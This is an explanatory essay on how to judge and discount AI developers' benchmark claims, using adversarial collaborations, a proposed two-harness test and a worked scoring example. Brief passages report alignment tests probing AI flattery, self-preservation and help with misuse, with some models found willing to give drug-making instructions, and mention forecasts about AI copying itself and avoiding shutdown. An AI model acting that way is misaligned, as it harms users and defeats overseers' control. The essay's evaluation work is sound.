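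Gyges is right about the authority. An evaluator that needs permission to return has a reason to avoid offending its host, and a developer can choose whom to invite. But METR publicly reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the best evidence, which a captured evaluator would be unlikely to do. These reports deserve more trust than a developer's account of itself, but less than an audit by an auditor the company can't turn away.

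### Claims that a computer can check

It hardly matters who judges a claim if a computer can check it. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a type of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. An internal Claude model found the results, and the proofs are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anyone with the files can run the check, and Anthropic's commercial interest can't affect the outcome.

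The number of attempts doesn't matter either. A proof is valid even if the model failed 99 times before finding it, whereas the best benchmark score from 100 runs would be too high.

The computer checks only that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions, so readers still needed experts to judge whether the theorem describes the encryption people use and how worried they should be. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, examined the main result, a faster quantum algorithm for certain lattice problems. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the algorithm doesn't break the US encryption standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA, though the panel expects the attack to improve. The experts could concentrate on what the result meant because the computer had already checked the proofs.

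A proof shows that a model solved a problem at least once, but not how often it solves problems of that kind. To measure a success rate, someone has to choose the problems beforehand and count the failures. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test that does this with 68 mathematical problems that were open in August 2026. Models must prove or disprove each one in Lean within a fixed budget. No solutions existed for developers to train on when Epoch set the test, and it has no answer key that could contain errors.

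Even this test will become less reliable, because later models may train on published solutions. It also has only 68 problems, so a model that solved 17 would score 25% with a standard error of about 5 points. Few of the abilities that developers advertise can be tested this way, since no computer can prove that a research report is sound or that a customer got good advice.

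## Adversarial collaboration between developers and critics

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together and say beforehand what they expect it to show. Designing the test together matters because, even with a fair outside judge, a developer may choose a test that suits its model, and a critic may choose one that the model will fail.

### The procedure

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method after years of arguing with critics in journals. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, recommend roughly these steps:

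1. Each side states what it predicts and which results would change its mind, at least a little.
2. The two sides design the test together, and a neutral arbiter settles any disagreements.
3. The arbiter records how each side would interpret results it doesn't expect, then collects the data.
4. Each side may propose one more experiment after seeing the results.
5. Everyone publishes a joint article, with separate discussions if they still disagree. If one side pulls out, the arbiter may publish with the other.

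They thought the method was new, but later acknowledged in an *Erratum* (2001) that Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke had done something similar in 1988.

Preregistration only commits a developer to a test that it chose itself. Here, an opponent has to accept the test too.

### Kahneman and Hertwig on the Linda problem

Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and asked people how likely various statements about her were. Most people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

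Ralph Hertwig argued that the error disappears when people estimate how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. Kahneman had found that the error persisted when separate groups of people judged each description. Hertwig replied that some of these people had misread "bank tellers and feminists" as meaning everyone in either group, as in "we invited friends and colleagues". He proposed the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" and predicted that it would remove the error, while Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't.

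Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. In the first experiment, people also estimated the number of high-school teachers, an unrelated "filler" category. The results supported Kahneman. Hertwig then proposed an experiment without fillers, and Kahneman proposed one with five. The table gives the average estimates and those from a later replication.

| Description | One filler | No fillers | Five fillers | Replication, no fillers |
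|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

Without fillers, the error disappeared for Hertwig's phrase, a result Kahneman called a complete surprise. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause of the error, and Kahneman accepted that some conditions prevent it. But they still disagreed about why the fillers mattered. Hertwig thought people compared the fillers with the bank tellers and lowered their estimates. Kahneman thought people reasoned more carefully when they had only one description to consider.

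The result they were explaining may have been partly luck. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) repeated the test without fillers on 1,032 people, about 250 for each description. The original had about 96. This time the error occurred with both phrases, as Kahneman had first predicted. The participants were online workers instead of students, which might also explain the difference. The replication found no error with a second character, James.

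### Two theories of consciousness

A much larger collaboration began in 2018. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that we become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts it widely. Integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the parts of a system influence one another, and the theory's supporters place consciousness mainly at the back of the brain.

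The theories' leading supporters helped design the tests, and neutral laboratories collected and analysed the data. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out in advance which results would support or count against each theory.

In the first experiment, 256 people looked at faces, objects and letters for between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds while researchers recorded their brain activity in three ways. Workspace theory predicted a brief burst of activity at the front of the brain when an image appeared and another when it vanished. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back would stay active and synchronised with each other for as long as the image was visible.

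Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, report that both theories got some predictions right and important ones wrong, and they declined to name a winner. There was generally no burst of activity when the image vanished. Activity at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image, but the areas there didn't stay synchronised.

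Kahneman had warned the project's leaders that adversaries don't change their minds. When they get an unwelcome result, "their IQ leaps 15 points" as they find ways to explain it, according to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023). Stanislas Dehaene, the main architect of workspace theory, suggested that the second burst was missing because people's minds had wandered. Melanie Boly, who supports integrated information theory, blamed the missing synchrony on limited sampling. There is some support for Boly's explanation, since only 12 of the electrodes implanted in patients' brains were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 at the front.

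A reply from the workspace side, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, argues that the experiment couldn't test the theory's most central predictions, about how conscious and unconscious processing differ, because every image was clearly visible. That criticism of the first experiment is fair, but Dehaene had agreed to the design, and the protocol includes a second experiment with images that people sometimes miss. The supporters' explanations may be right, but readers can see that they came after the results.

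People outside the collaboration objected too. The New York Times (2025) reports that 124 experts signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience and saying that the experiment hadn't tested its fundamental claims. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, who praised the study, said the most one can hope for is that "other people may change their minds". The dispute continues, and *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test both theories in monkeys and mice.

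### Forecasts of an AI catastrophe

The third case was a debate rather than an experiment. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group were all experts in the field, while nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and looking for questions whose answers, mostly due by 2030, would change their forecasts.

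In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024), the worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the project's arguments weren't why they changed their forecasts.

One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar group would report that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expects the answer to one of its top questions to narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of participants by only about 1.2 points. So the two groups disagreed mainly about the longer term. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median worried participant expected this in 2045.

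Each group in the project could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed. They still differed on how far to trust arguments with many theoretical steps and on how quickly the world can change.

### What would carry over to AI evaluations

Disputes about capability scores should be relatively easy to settle, because developers and critics can run a test within days and often disagree about a number that both accept as relevant. In the Chatbot Arena dispute, for example, the two sides could have agreed to measure how much a developer's private variants differed in quality.

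The nearest precedent came in 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models for alignment, meaning whether models behave as people intend, rather than for capability. The companies looked for problems such as flattery of users, self-preservation and help with misuse, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025) reports that OpenAI said it was mainly interested in "model propensities for harmful action".

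Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI found a seriously misaligned model when they tested each other's models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, such as giving detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI let a competitor publish these unflattering results. But each company chose its own tests and wrote its own report, and there were no competing predictions and no arbiter, so this was an exchange of audits rather than an adversarial collaboration.

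Developers and critics don't seem to have run a full adversarial collaboration on a capability claim since then. The closest case in 2026 is probably the dispute between OpenAI and ARC Prize over ARC-AGI-3, but the two organizations hadn't agreed in advance what it would mean if two harnesses produced different scores.

### A two-harness test

Suppose a developer announces that its model solves 80% of programming tasks, and a sceptic suspects that the score depends on a harness tuned to familiar tasks. They could settle much of this as follows:

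1. The developer fixes the model version. Both sides get the same access to it, the same token budget and the same time to build a harness, and then give their harnesses to an arbiter.
2. Each side names software projects that it considers typical. The arbiter draws 500 recent tasks at random from each side's projects and has engineers check that the tests are fair.
3. The arbiter runs both harnesses on all 1,000 tasks.
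4. A third party grades the answers blind, and the arbiter publishes all the scores.

Without the random draw, the developer could submit tasks that its model had already solved, and the sceptic could submit tasks that the model had failed. Before the test, both sides would sign a table like this one.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| All four scores are near 80% | The claim holds for both sets of tasks and doesn't depend on the developer's harness |
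| The developer's harness leads by the same amount on both sets | The harness is better in general, so its users benefit and other users should expect less |
| Each harness does relatively better on its owner's tasks | At least one side has tuned its harness to its own kind of task |
| Both harnesses score lower on the sceptic's tasks, by the same amount | Those tasks are harder or less familiar to the model, and the sides must argue about which set is more typical |
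| The sceptic's harness leads on both sets | The developer's harness was holding the model back |
| All four scores are far below 80% | The published score came from easier or leaked tasks, or from settings that neither harness reproduces |

Real results would probably mix several of these patterns. Suppose the developer predicts that its harness will solve at least 75% of all tasks, the sceptic predicts at most 60%, and the scores are as follows.

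| | Developer's tasks | Sceptic's tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's harness | 80% | 62% | 71% |
| Sceptic's harness | 68% | 58% | 63% |

Both predictions were wrong. The developer's harness leads by 12 points on its own side's tasks but by only 4 on the sceptic's. The difference between these leads,

(80 − 68) − (62 − 58) = 8 points,

is evidence of tuning, but it doesn't show who did it. To find out, the arbiter could also run a plain harness that neither side built. If that scored 66% on the developer's tasks and 52% on the sceptic's, the developer's harness would be 14 and 10 points better than the plain one, and the sceptic's 2 and 6 points better. Each side would then have gained 4 points from tuning to its own tasks.

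The test needs many tasks. If the two harnesses get different results on 20% of tasks, with one attempt at each, the standard error of the 8-point difference is about 2.8 points with 500 tasks from each side. With 200 from each side, it is about 4.4 points, and chance could explain the difference. The sides might then argue over noise, as Hertwig and Kahneman may have done.

Developers and critics should also agree on how to combine conflicting results. Ferrante and colleagues say their field urgently needs a formal method for this. Another consciousness project, described in *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, has chosen a Bayesian scoring scheme in advance. For a capability claim, naming one main score would often be enough.

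### Cost, speed and access

The computing would be fairly cheap. At $10 an attempt, as in AISI's hacking tests, running two harnesses once on each of 1,000 tasks would cost about $20,000. People's time would cost more. If two engineers each spent an hour per task checking the results, they would need 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for one person. That is too much for every score in an announcement, but reasonable for a claim that many customers or a regulator will rely on.

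Speed is a more serious problem. The consciousness project took seven years to publish its first main results, while Anthropic published system cards for Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 in September. A collaboration that starts after a launch may finish when few people still use the model. The two sides could instead agree on the rules and the arbiter once, then repeat the test with new tasks for each major model. Some findings would also remain useful after the model is replaced, such as how much of a harness's advantage carries over to unfamiliar projects.

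Even with equal access during the test, the developer would have an advantage, because it will have worked with the model for months before launch and may know which tool formats the model handles best. A low score from the sceptic's harness might therefore reflect the sceptic's inexperience with the model. The developer could reduce this problem by sharing its notes on how to use the model, though it might not want competitors to see them.

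A developer can also refuse to take part. Mellers and colleagues hoped that scholars would come to feel obliged to accept offers of adversarial collaboration, but a company with a flattering score has little reason to risk losing it. A large customer could give the company a reason by making the joint test a condition of buying.

A claim about how much real work a model can do needs an opponent who doesn't sell models. A rival developer has the skill and computing power, and is a real adversary on the question of whose model is better. But both developers gain if the public believes that AI in general is highly capable, so neither has much reason to object to a lenient grader or easy tasks that raise both scores. A sceptic who doesn't sell models may still have a reputation that depends on low scores, and might build a poor harness or propose unusually awkward projects. The arbiter could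 publish the rules and the lists of projects before the test, so that outsiders can object to assumptions that suit either side or both.

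## How to discount a reported score, with a worked example

Most readers can't arrange a joint test with the developer and must decide from its announcement alone how far to lower the reported score. The discount depends on what they want the score to predict, so they may need several discounts for one announcement.

In this invented example, a developer announces that its new model solves 78% of a public programming benchmark. According to the notes, the developer ran 477 of the 500 tasks, tried eight harness settings and reported the score from the best one. It copied its rivals' scores from their own reports, and the closest rival scored 74%.

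### The procedure

1. Decide what the score should predict: the same test run again, new tasks of the same kind, real work, or the lead over a rival.
2. Calculate what the announcement allows, such as the effect of missing tasks and the standard error.
3. Estimate the selection effect as a range.
4. Look for a score on new tasks. If there is one, start again from that score and drop the estimates it replaces.
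5. For real work, adjust for grading errors.
6. For a comparison, treat both models the same way and widen the range if their harnesses differed.

The table shows which corrections matter for each purpose.

| Source of error | Same test again | New tasks of the same kind | Real work | Lead over a rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tasks | Only if the new run includes them | Small effect | Small effect | Yes, if the rival ran them |
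| Selection among settings | Only the luck of the run | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the rival's developer selected as much |
| Contamination | No | Yes | Yes | Only if it helped one model more |
| Grading errors | No | No, if the reader wants to predict passes | Yes | Only if they favour one model |
| Harness | No | No, if the reader will use the same one | Yes, if the reader's tools differ | Yes |

NIST's *New Report* (2026) separates the first two purposes in its statistical guidance by distinguishing "benchmark accuracy", performance on the benchmark's own questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on similar questions in general. The two need different margins of error. For the invented score, the usual standard error is √(0.78 × 0.22 / 477), or 1.9 percentage points. This is about right for new tasks but too large for a rerun, which uses the same tasks. Two models can therefore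 differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on similar questions in general.

### Missing tasks and selection

A score of 78% on 477 tasks means the model solved 372. If it had failed all 23 missing tasks, its full score would be 372/500, or 74.4%. If it had solved them all, the score would be 395/500, or 79.0%.

This range is always as wide as the share of missing tasks, here 4.6%. It can be far wider when a grading program ignores answers it can't read. In the audit by Berriche and colleagues, one model that scored 100% this way could have had a true score as low as 9.4%.

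In the invented case, the extremes are unlikely. If the model would have solved between 50% and 78% of the missing tasks, its score on the full set would be between 76.7% and 78%.

The choice among eight settings probably matters a little more. If the settings are equally good and their scores share 70% of the error variance, the best-of-N formula gives an excess of 1.9 × 1.42 × √0.3, or about 1.5 points. But an outsider has to guess the 70%, and if the settings differ in quality, less of the winner's lead is luck. The next table gives the expected luck in the winning score under several assumptions.

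| Share of error variance in common | Settings equally good | Settings differ by 2 points (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 70% | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.2 |

A reader should therefore allow for roughly 0 to 2 points. If the developer published all eight scores, the reader could make a better estimate. Suppose the scores averaged 75.2%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. If they share 70% of their error variance, then by the shrinkage formula about 1.2 points of the winner's 2.8-point lead over that average would be luck.

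These figures assume that the developer chose all eight settings before seeing any results. If its engineers wrote each new setting after studying the last one's failures, they may have fitted the harness to these particular tasks. The excess could then be several times larger, and it couldn't be calculated from the number of settings alone.

The developer could remove most of the luck without rerunning anything. It already has results for all eight settings, so it can choose the best one on half of the tasks and score it on the other half, as Zhang and colleagues did with prompts. They also checked, in 176 cases, whether tuned prompts beat the default prompt. Choosing and scoring on the same questions gave the right verdict 109 times, while splitting the questions gave it 135 times. The rule they used to judge which verdicts were right doesn't quite match either method, but the result shows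 that overstating a score by a few points can reverse a conclusion.

Readers who won't use the winning setting need a larger correction. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) covers embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, and reports that most of their published scores were above the median across plausible prompts. In the invented example, someone who picks one of the eight settings without testing them should expect about 75.2%, the average, rather than 78%.

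The discount is smaller for a reader who only wants to know whether the number is reproducible, because rerunning the same tasks removes only the luck of the original run. If that luck accounts for half of the 1.5 points, a rerun should give about 77%, plus or minus 2 points by chance.

### A fresh test instead of a guess

The benchmark is public, so the model may have seen some of the answers in training. The evidence on how much this raises scores varies widely. Strong models showed little or no drop on new arithmetic problems, while disguising the tasks in SWE-bench Verified lowered four models' scores by 6 to 14 points. Subtracting 1.5 points for selection and 0 to 14 for contamination would leave a score between about 62% and 76%.

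A fresh test set replaces the guess with a measurement. Suppose an outside tester collects 300 new tasks of the same kind, keeps them secret and runs the model once on each, using the developer's best-scoring setting. The model solves 207 of them, or 69%. The standard error is 2.7 points, so the 95% range is about 64% to 74%. This range isn't much narrower than the guessed one, but it is based on this model's results instead of experience with other models.

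The standard statistical advice, which Miller (2024) gives in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, is for developers to publish a standard error with every score. For the original 78%, the 95% range would have been 74.3% to 81.7%, but the score on new tasks falls well outside it. Miller's formula correctly accounts for chance in which tasks are in the benchmark, but not for selection, contamination or grading errors, so a narrow range can be centred on the wrong number.

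Even the allowance for luck can be too small when tasks come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for the grouping, compared with 0.44 without doing so. Programming tasks from the same project may have the same problem, because a model trained on the project's code will tend to do well on all of them. The tester should therefore draw the 300 new tasks from many projects.

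The new tasks may also be harder than the old ones. Suppose a similar model that can't have seen either set of tasks scores 3 points lower on the new set. A reader whose own work resembles the new tasks should still use 69%. A reader who wants to know how the model would do on unseen tasks as hard as the old ones should use about 72%.

Scores from independent tests on data that developers haven't seen may become easier to find. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* (2026) describes a programme of such tests.

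Until somebody runs a fresh test, the model's other scores offer a weaker check. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes a method that predicts a model's missing scores from its known ones, using 2,604 public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Half of its predictions were within 4.6 points of the actual score. If the method predicted 70% for the invented model, the 8-point gap from the reported score would be a reason to ask the developer questions. But the gap wouldn't measure how inflated the score is, because many predictions miss by that much and a model can be better at programming than at other things. Many of the 2,604 results also came from developers, so the method would miss any inflation common to all of them.

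### Counting the same error twice

The model scored 9 points lower on the new tasks than on the old ones. The tester reran the winning setting on the new tasks, where its earlier luck didn't carry over, so subtracting another 1.5 points for selection would count that luck twice. The 9-point drop also includes contamination, any difference in difficulty and the chance error in both scores.

With a control model 3 points lower on the new tasks, the reader can divide up the drop roughly as follows:

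9 = 3 (harder tasks) + 1.5 (selection) + 4.5 (contamination and other overfitting).

This division helps explain the drop, but it isn't needed for the forecast. The division is also uncertain, because the 9-point drop has a standard error of about 3.3 points, before allowing for any error in the control.

Some selection effects remain even on a fresh test. If the developer chose to advertise this benchmark because its model is unusually good at this kind of task, the model will also do well on new tasks of the same kind. The 69% is then a fair forecast for such tasks but a poor one for programming in general.

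Double counting can make the discounted score too low. A reader might subtract 1.5 points for selection, 5 for the average gap between developers' and outsiders' scores, and 9 for the drop on unseen tasks. This gives 62.5%, even though the model scored 69% on the unseen tasks.

Grading errors and contamination can overlap in the same way. A model may pass a faulty task only because it remembers what the hidden test requires. If an auditor rejects that pass and the reader also subtracts an estimate for contamination, the reader has removed the same task twice. The simplest way to avoid this is to audit the grading on the fresh tasks and apply any remaining discounts to that result.

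### Real work

For someone who wants working software, a pass is useful only if the fix is correct. Suppose engineers check 100 randomly chosen passes from the fresh test and find clear faults in 20. They also check 50 of the failures and find that 5 were correct fixes that the tests wrongly rejected. The corrected score is

69% × 0.80 + 31% × 0.10 = 58.3%.

The audit lowers the score by about 11 points, more than the corrections for missing tasks, selection and contamination combined. Allowing for the small samples, the discounted score is between about 51% and 65%.

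A stricter standard would lower it further. If the reviewers rejected 40% of the passing fixes, about the share that METR's maintainers wouldn't merge, the model would produce an acceptable fix on 41% of the tasks, before counting any fixes wrongly marked as failures. The right correction therefore depends on what the reader counts as success. A team that reviews and edits every change can use the higher figure, but a team that wants to merge the first attempt unread needs the lower one.

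The correct adjustment for grading can also be upward. For its capabilities index, which combines 59 benchmarks into one measure of model ability, Epoch AI rescales scores on benchmarks with a known error rate so that the highest possible score becomes 100%. It puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath's easier tiers at 43%, which makes the highest possible score 57%, so a score of 40% would become 40/0.57, or about 70%.

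This rule works only if no model can pass a faulty question. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If the invented benchmark had the same share of faulty questions, the rule would raise the score from 78% to 93%. Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on the real benchmark, which the rule would raise to an impossible 114%. The rule fails there because models do pass some faulty programming tasks. It suits FrontierMath better, since a model will rarely match a wrong answer in the key.

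The index also takes each model's highest score across settings such as reasoning effort, to capture the upper end of its abilities. That suits the purpose, but it brings back some of the winner's curse. Anyone using the index to forecast everyday performance should allow for this.

Readers whose tools differ from the developer's harness face a further drop in performance, which the audit doesn't measure. In CAIS's tests of OpenAI's models, this kind of drop averaged 13 points. The easiest way for readers to find out how well the model works with their own tools is to try it on a few dozen recent tasks from their work.

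### The lead over the rival

The invented announcement shows a lead of 4 points, 78% to 74%. If the rival ran all 500 tasks, the true lead could be anywhere from 0.4 to 5 points because of the missing tasks alone.

Chance is a bigger problem. The standard errors are 1.9 points for the developer's model and 2.0 for the rival. If a reader has only the two totals, the standard error of the difference is √(1.9² + 2.0²), or about 2.7 points, so a 4-point lead isn't statistically significant. Miller recommends comparing the models task by task instead. Both models tend to find the same tasks hard, which cancels part of the error:

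√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂),

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the two standard errors and r is the correlation between the models' results on each task. With r = 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.9 points, and the same lead becomes just significant. But the reader can do this calculation only if both developers publish their results for each task. Miller also estimates that a benchmark needs about 1,000 questions to detect a 3-point difference reliably, even under favourable assumptions.

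None of this accounts for the copied score. Türkoğlu notes that a developer sometimes has to copy a score because it can't run the other model. But the settings behind a copied score are often unpublished. Of the 61 sources McFadyen and colleagues checked, 42 gave no token budget and 57 gave no step limit. Lin and Lin collected 148 developer-reported benchmarks and excluded 38 from one of their checks because the test protocols conflicted.

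The resulting differences can be large. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which several organisations had reported the same measure for the same model, and in 94 of them the scores differed by more than 5%. Some of those gaps will be due to chance, which the 5% threshold doesn't account for. In the CAIS tests, using one plain harness changed the gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by 10.5 points.

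The reader doesn't know which way a harness difference would move the invented lead, so allowing for it should widen the range without moving its midpoint. If we assume the model would have solved half of the missing tasks, and take off 0.7 points for selection as a compromise because the rival's developer may also have picked its best setting, the lead is about 2 points. The margin for chance is 5.4 points either way, and the CAIS case suggests allowing about 10 for the harness. The combined margin is √(5.4² + 10²), or about 11 points, so the model could be anywhere from 9 points behind to 13 ahead. Whatever discount they apply, buyers can't tell from the announcement which model is better. To find out, someone would have to run both models in the same harness.

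### Why one flat percentage is wrong

The same announcement has now produced very different answers.

| What the reader wants to predict | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| The same test run again | 77% | 75% to 79% |
| New tasks of the same kind | 69% | 64% to 74% |
| Fixes without clear faults | 58% | 51% to 65% |
| Lead over the rival | 2 points | 9 behind to 13 ahead |

A flat discount of 10% would be too large for the rerun, about right for new tasks and too small for real work. It would be useless for comparing the two models, since taking 10% off both scores leaves their order unchanged.

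SPAR Research's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), the most direct attempt to find a general figure, compares developers' scores with independent ones for the same model and benchmark. Across 194 pairs on 15 benchmarks, the developers' scores were 5.0 points higher on average, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 6.6. The gap didn't differ significantly between US and Chinese developers, so these data give no reason to discount the two groups differently.

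Taking 5 points off the invented score gives 73%. But the interval is for the average gap and is a poor guide to the gap for any one model. With 194 independent pairs, an interval that narrow implies that individual gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points, so some scores would need no discount and others 15 points or more. SPAR Research's *How We Built This* gives an example of a typical pair with a gap of 0.2 points, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 5.0 unless a few very large gaps pull the average up.

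Both scores in a pair come from the same public questions, so the 5-point gap doesn't include the effect of leaked answers or of grading faults that both testers share. Part of the gap may come from a less favourable harness in the independent test rather than exaggeration by the developer. SPAR Research used an AI model to match the pairs, and its own audit found 27 problems with the method, including a tendency to select reasoning models.

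The 5-point discount does badly on a simple test. Subtracting it from each of the eight GPQA Diamond scores that Epoch AI checked would have made seven of them less accurate. For the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it would have removed only half of the 10-point gap between Anthropic's score and Epoch's lower one. LLM Stats' *Coding claims vs hard evidence* lists some models whose independent results rank higher than their developers' claims, though LLM Stats is a commercial aggregator and its index depends on many of its own choices.

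An average from past gaps is most useful when the reader knows almost nothing else, for example when a developer publishes a score without saying how many tasks or settings it used. Even then, a range of 0 to 15 points is better than a single figure of 5. Once the reader has evidence about the particular score, they should use it in place of the average rather than add the two together.

Ranges also show which uncertainty is worth reducing. In the invented example, finding out about the 23 missing tasks would narrow the forecast for real work by a point or two at most, while a larger grading audit would narrow it much more.

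### What developers can disclose

Several groups have written checklists for reporting evaluations. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, covers the model version, the number of runs, a margin of error and the results of any major variations on the test. If the invented developer had followed it, readers would probably have the scores for all eight harness settings. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) proposes a scoring scheme that would pick up the 477 tasks and the missing harness details. Cost was the worst-reported item in the 12 papers it covers. A reader who knows the cost can often tell whether a score came from one attempt or the best of a thousand. NIST has also drafted advice on running automated benchmarks, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on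 the draft until March 2026.

Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the public results they examined lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test.

A complete checklist doesn't make a score accurate, since the invented developer could fill in every box and still have a model that scores 9 points lower on new tasks. The most valuable disclosures let a reader replace an estimate with a measurement.

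| Disclosure | Correction it removes | Sign that no discount is due |
|---|---|---|
| Every run and setting, with its score | The guess about selection | The headline score is the average, or comes from a setting that the developer registered beforehand |
| The full task list, with the result on each task | The range for missing tasks, and the wider margin for comparing totals | The developer ran every task |
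| Rivals' scores from a shared harness | The allowance for harness differences in a comparison | The lead holds in a plain harness as well as in each developer's own |
| A score on a held-out set | The guess about contamination, and the luck in the chosen setting | The held-out score matches the public one, on enough tasks to reveal a gap |
| Outside grading of random passes and failures | The guess about grading errors | Blinded graders arrive at about the same score as the tests |

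The invented developer already has its runs and task results, so it could publish them at almost no cost. A shared harness would require paying to run the rivals' models, and the last two disclosures need outsiders. A buyer with limited influence should therefore ask for the runs and task results first.

Each sign in the last column rules out only one correction. A developer that ran every task may still have chosen the best of eight settings, and a reproducible score may still come from leaked answers. On tests where a high score can lead to restrictions, a missing disclosure isn't a reason to lower the score, since the developer may have had little reason to look for a higher one.
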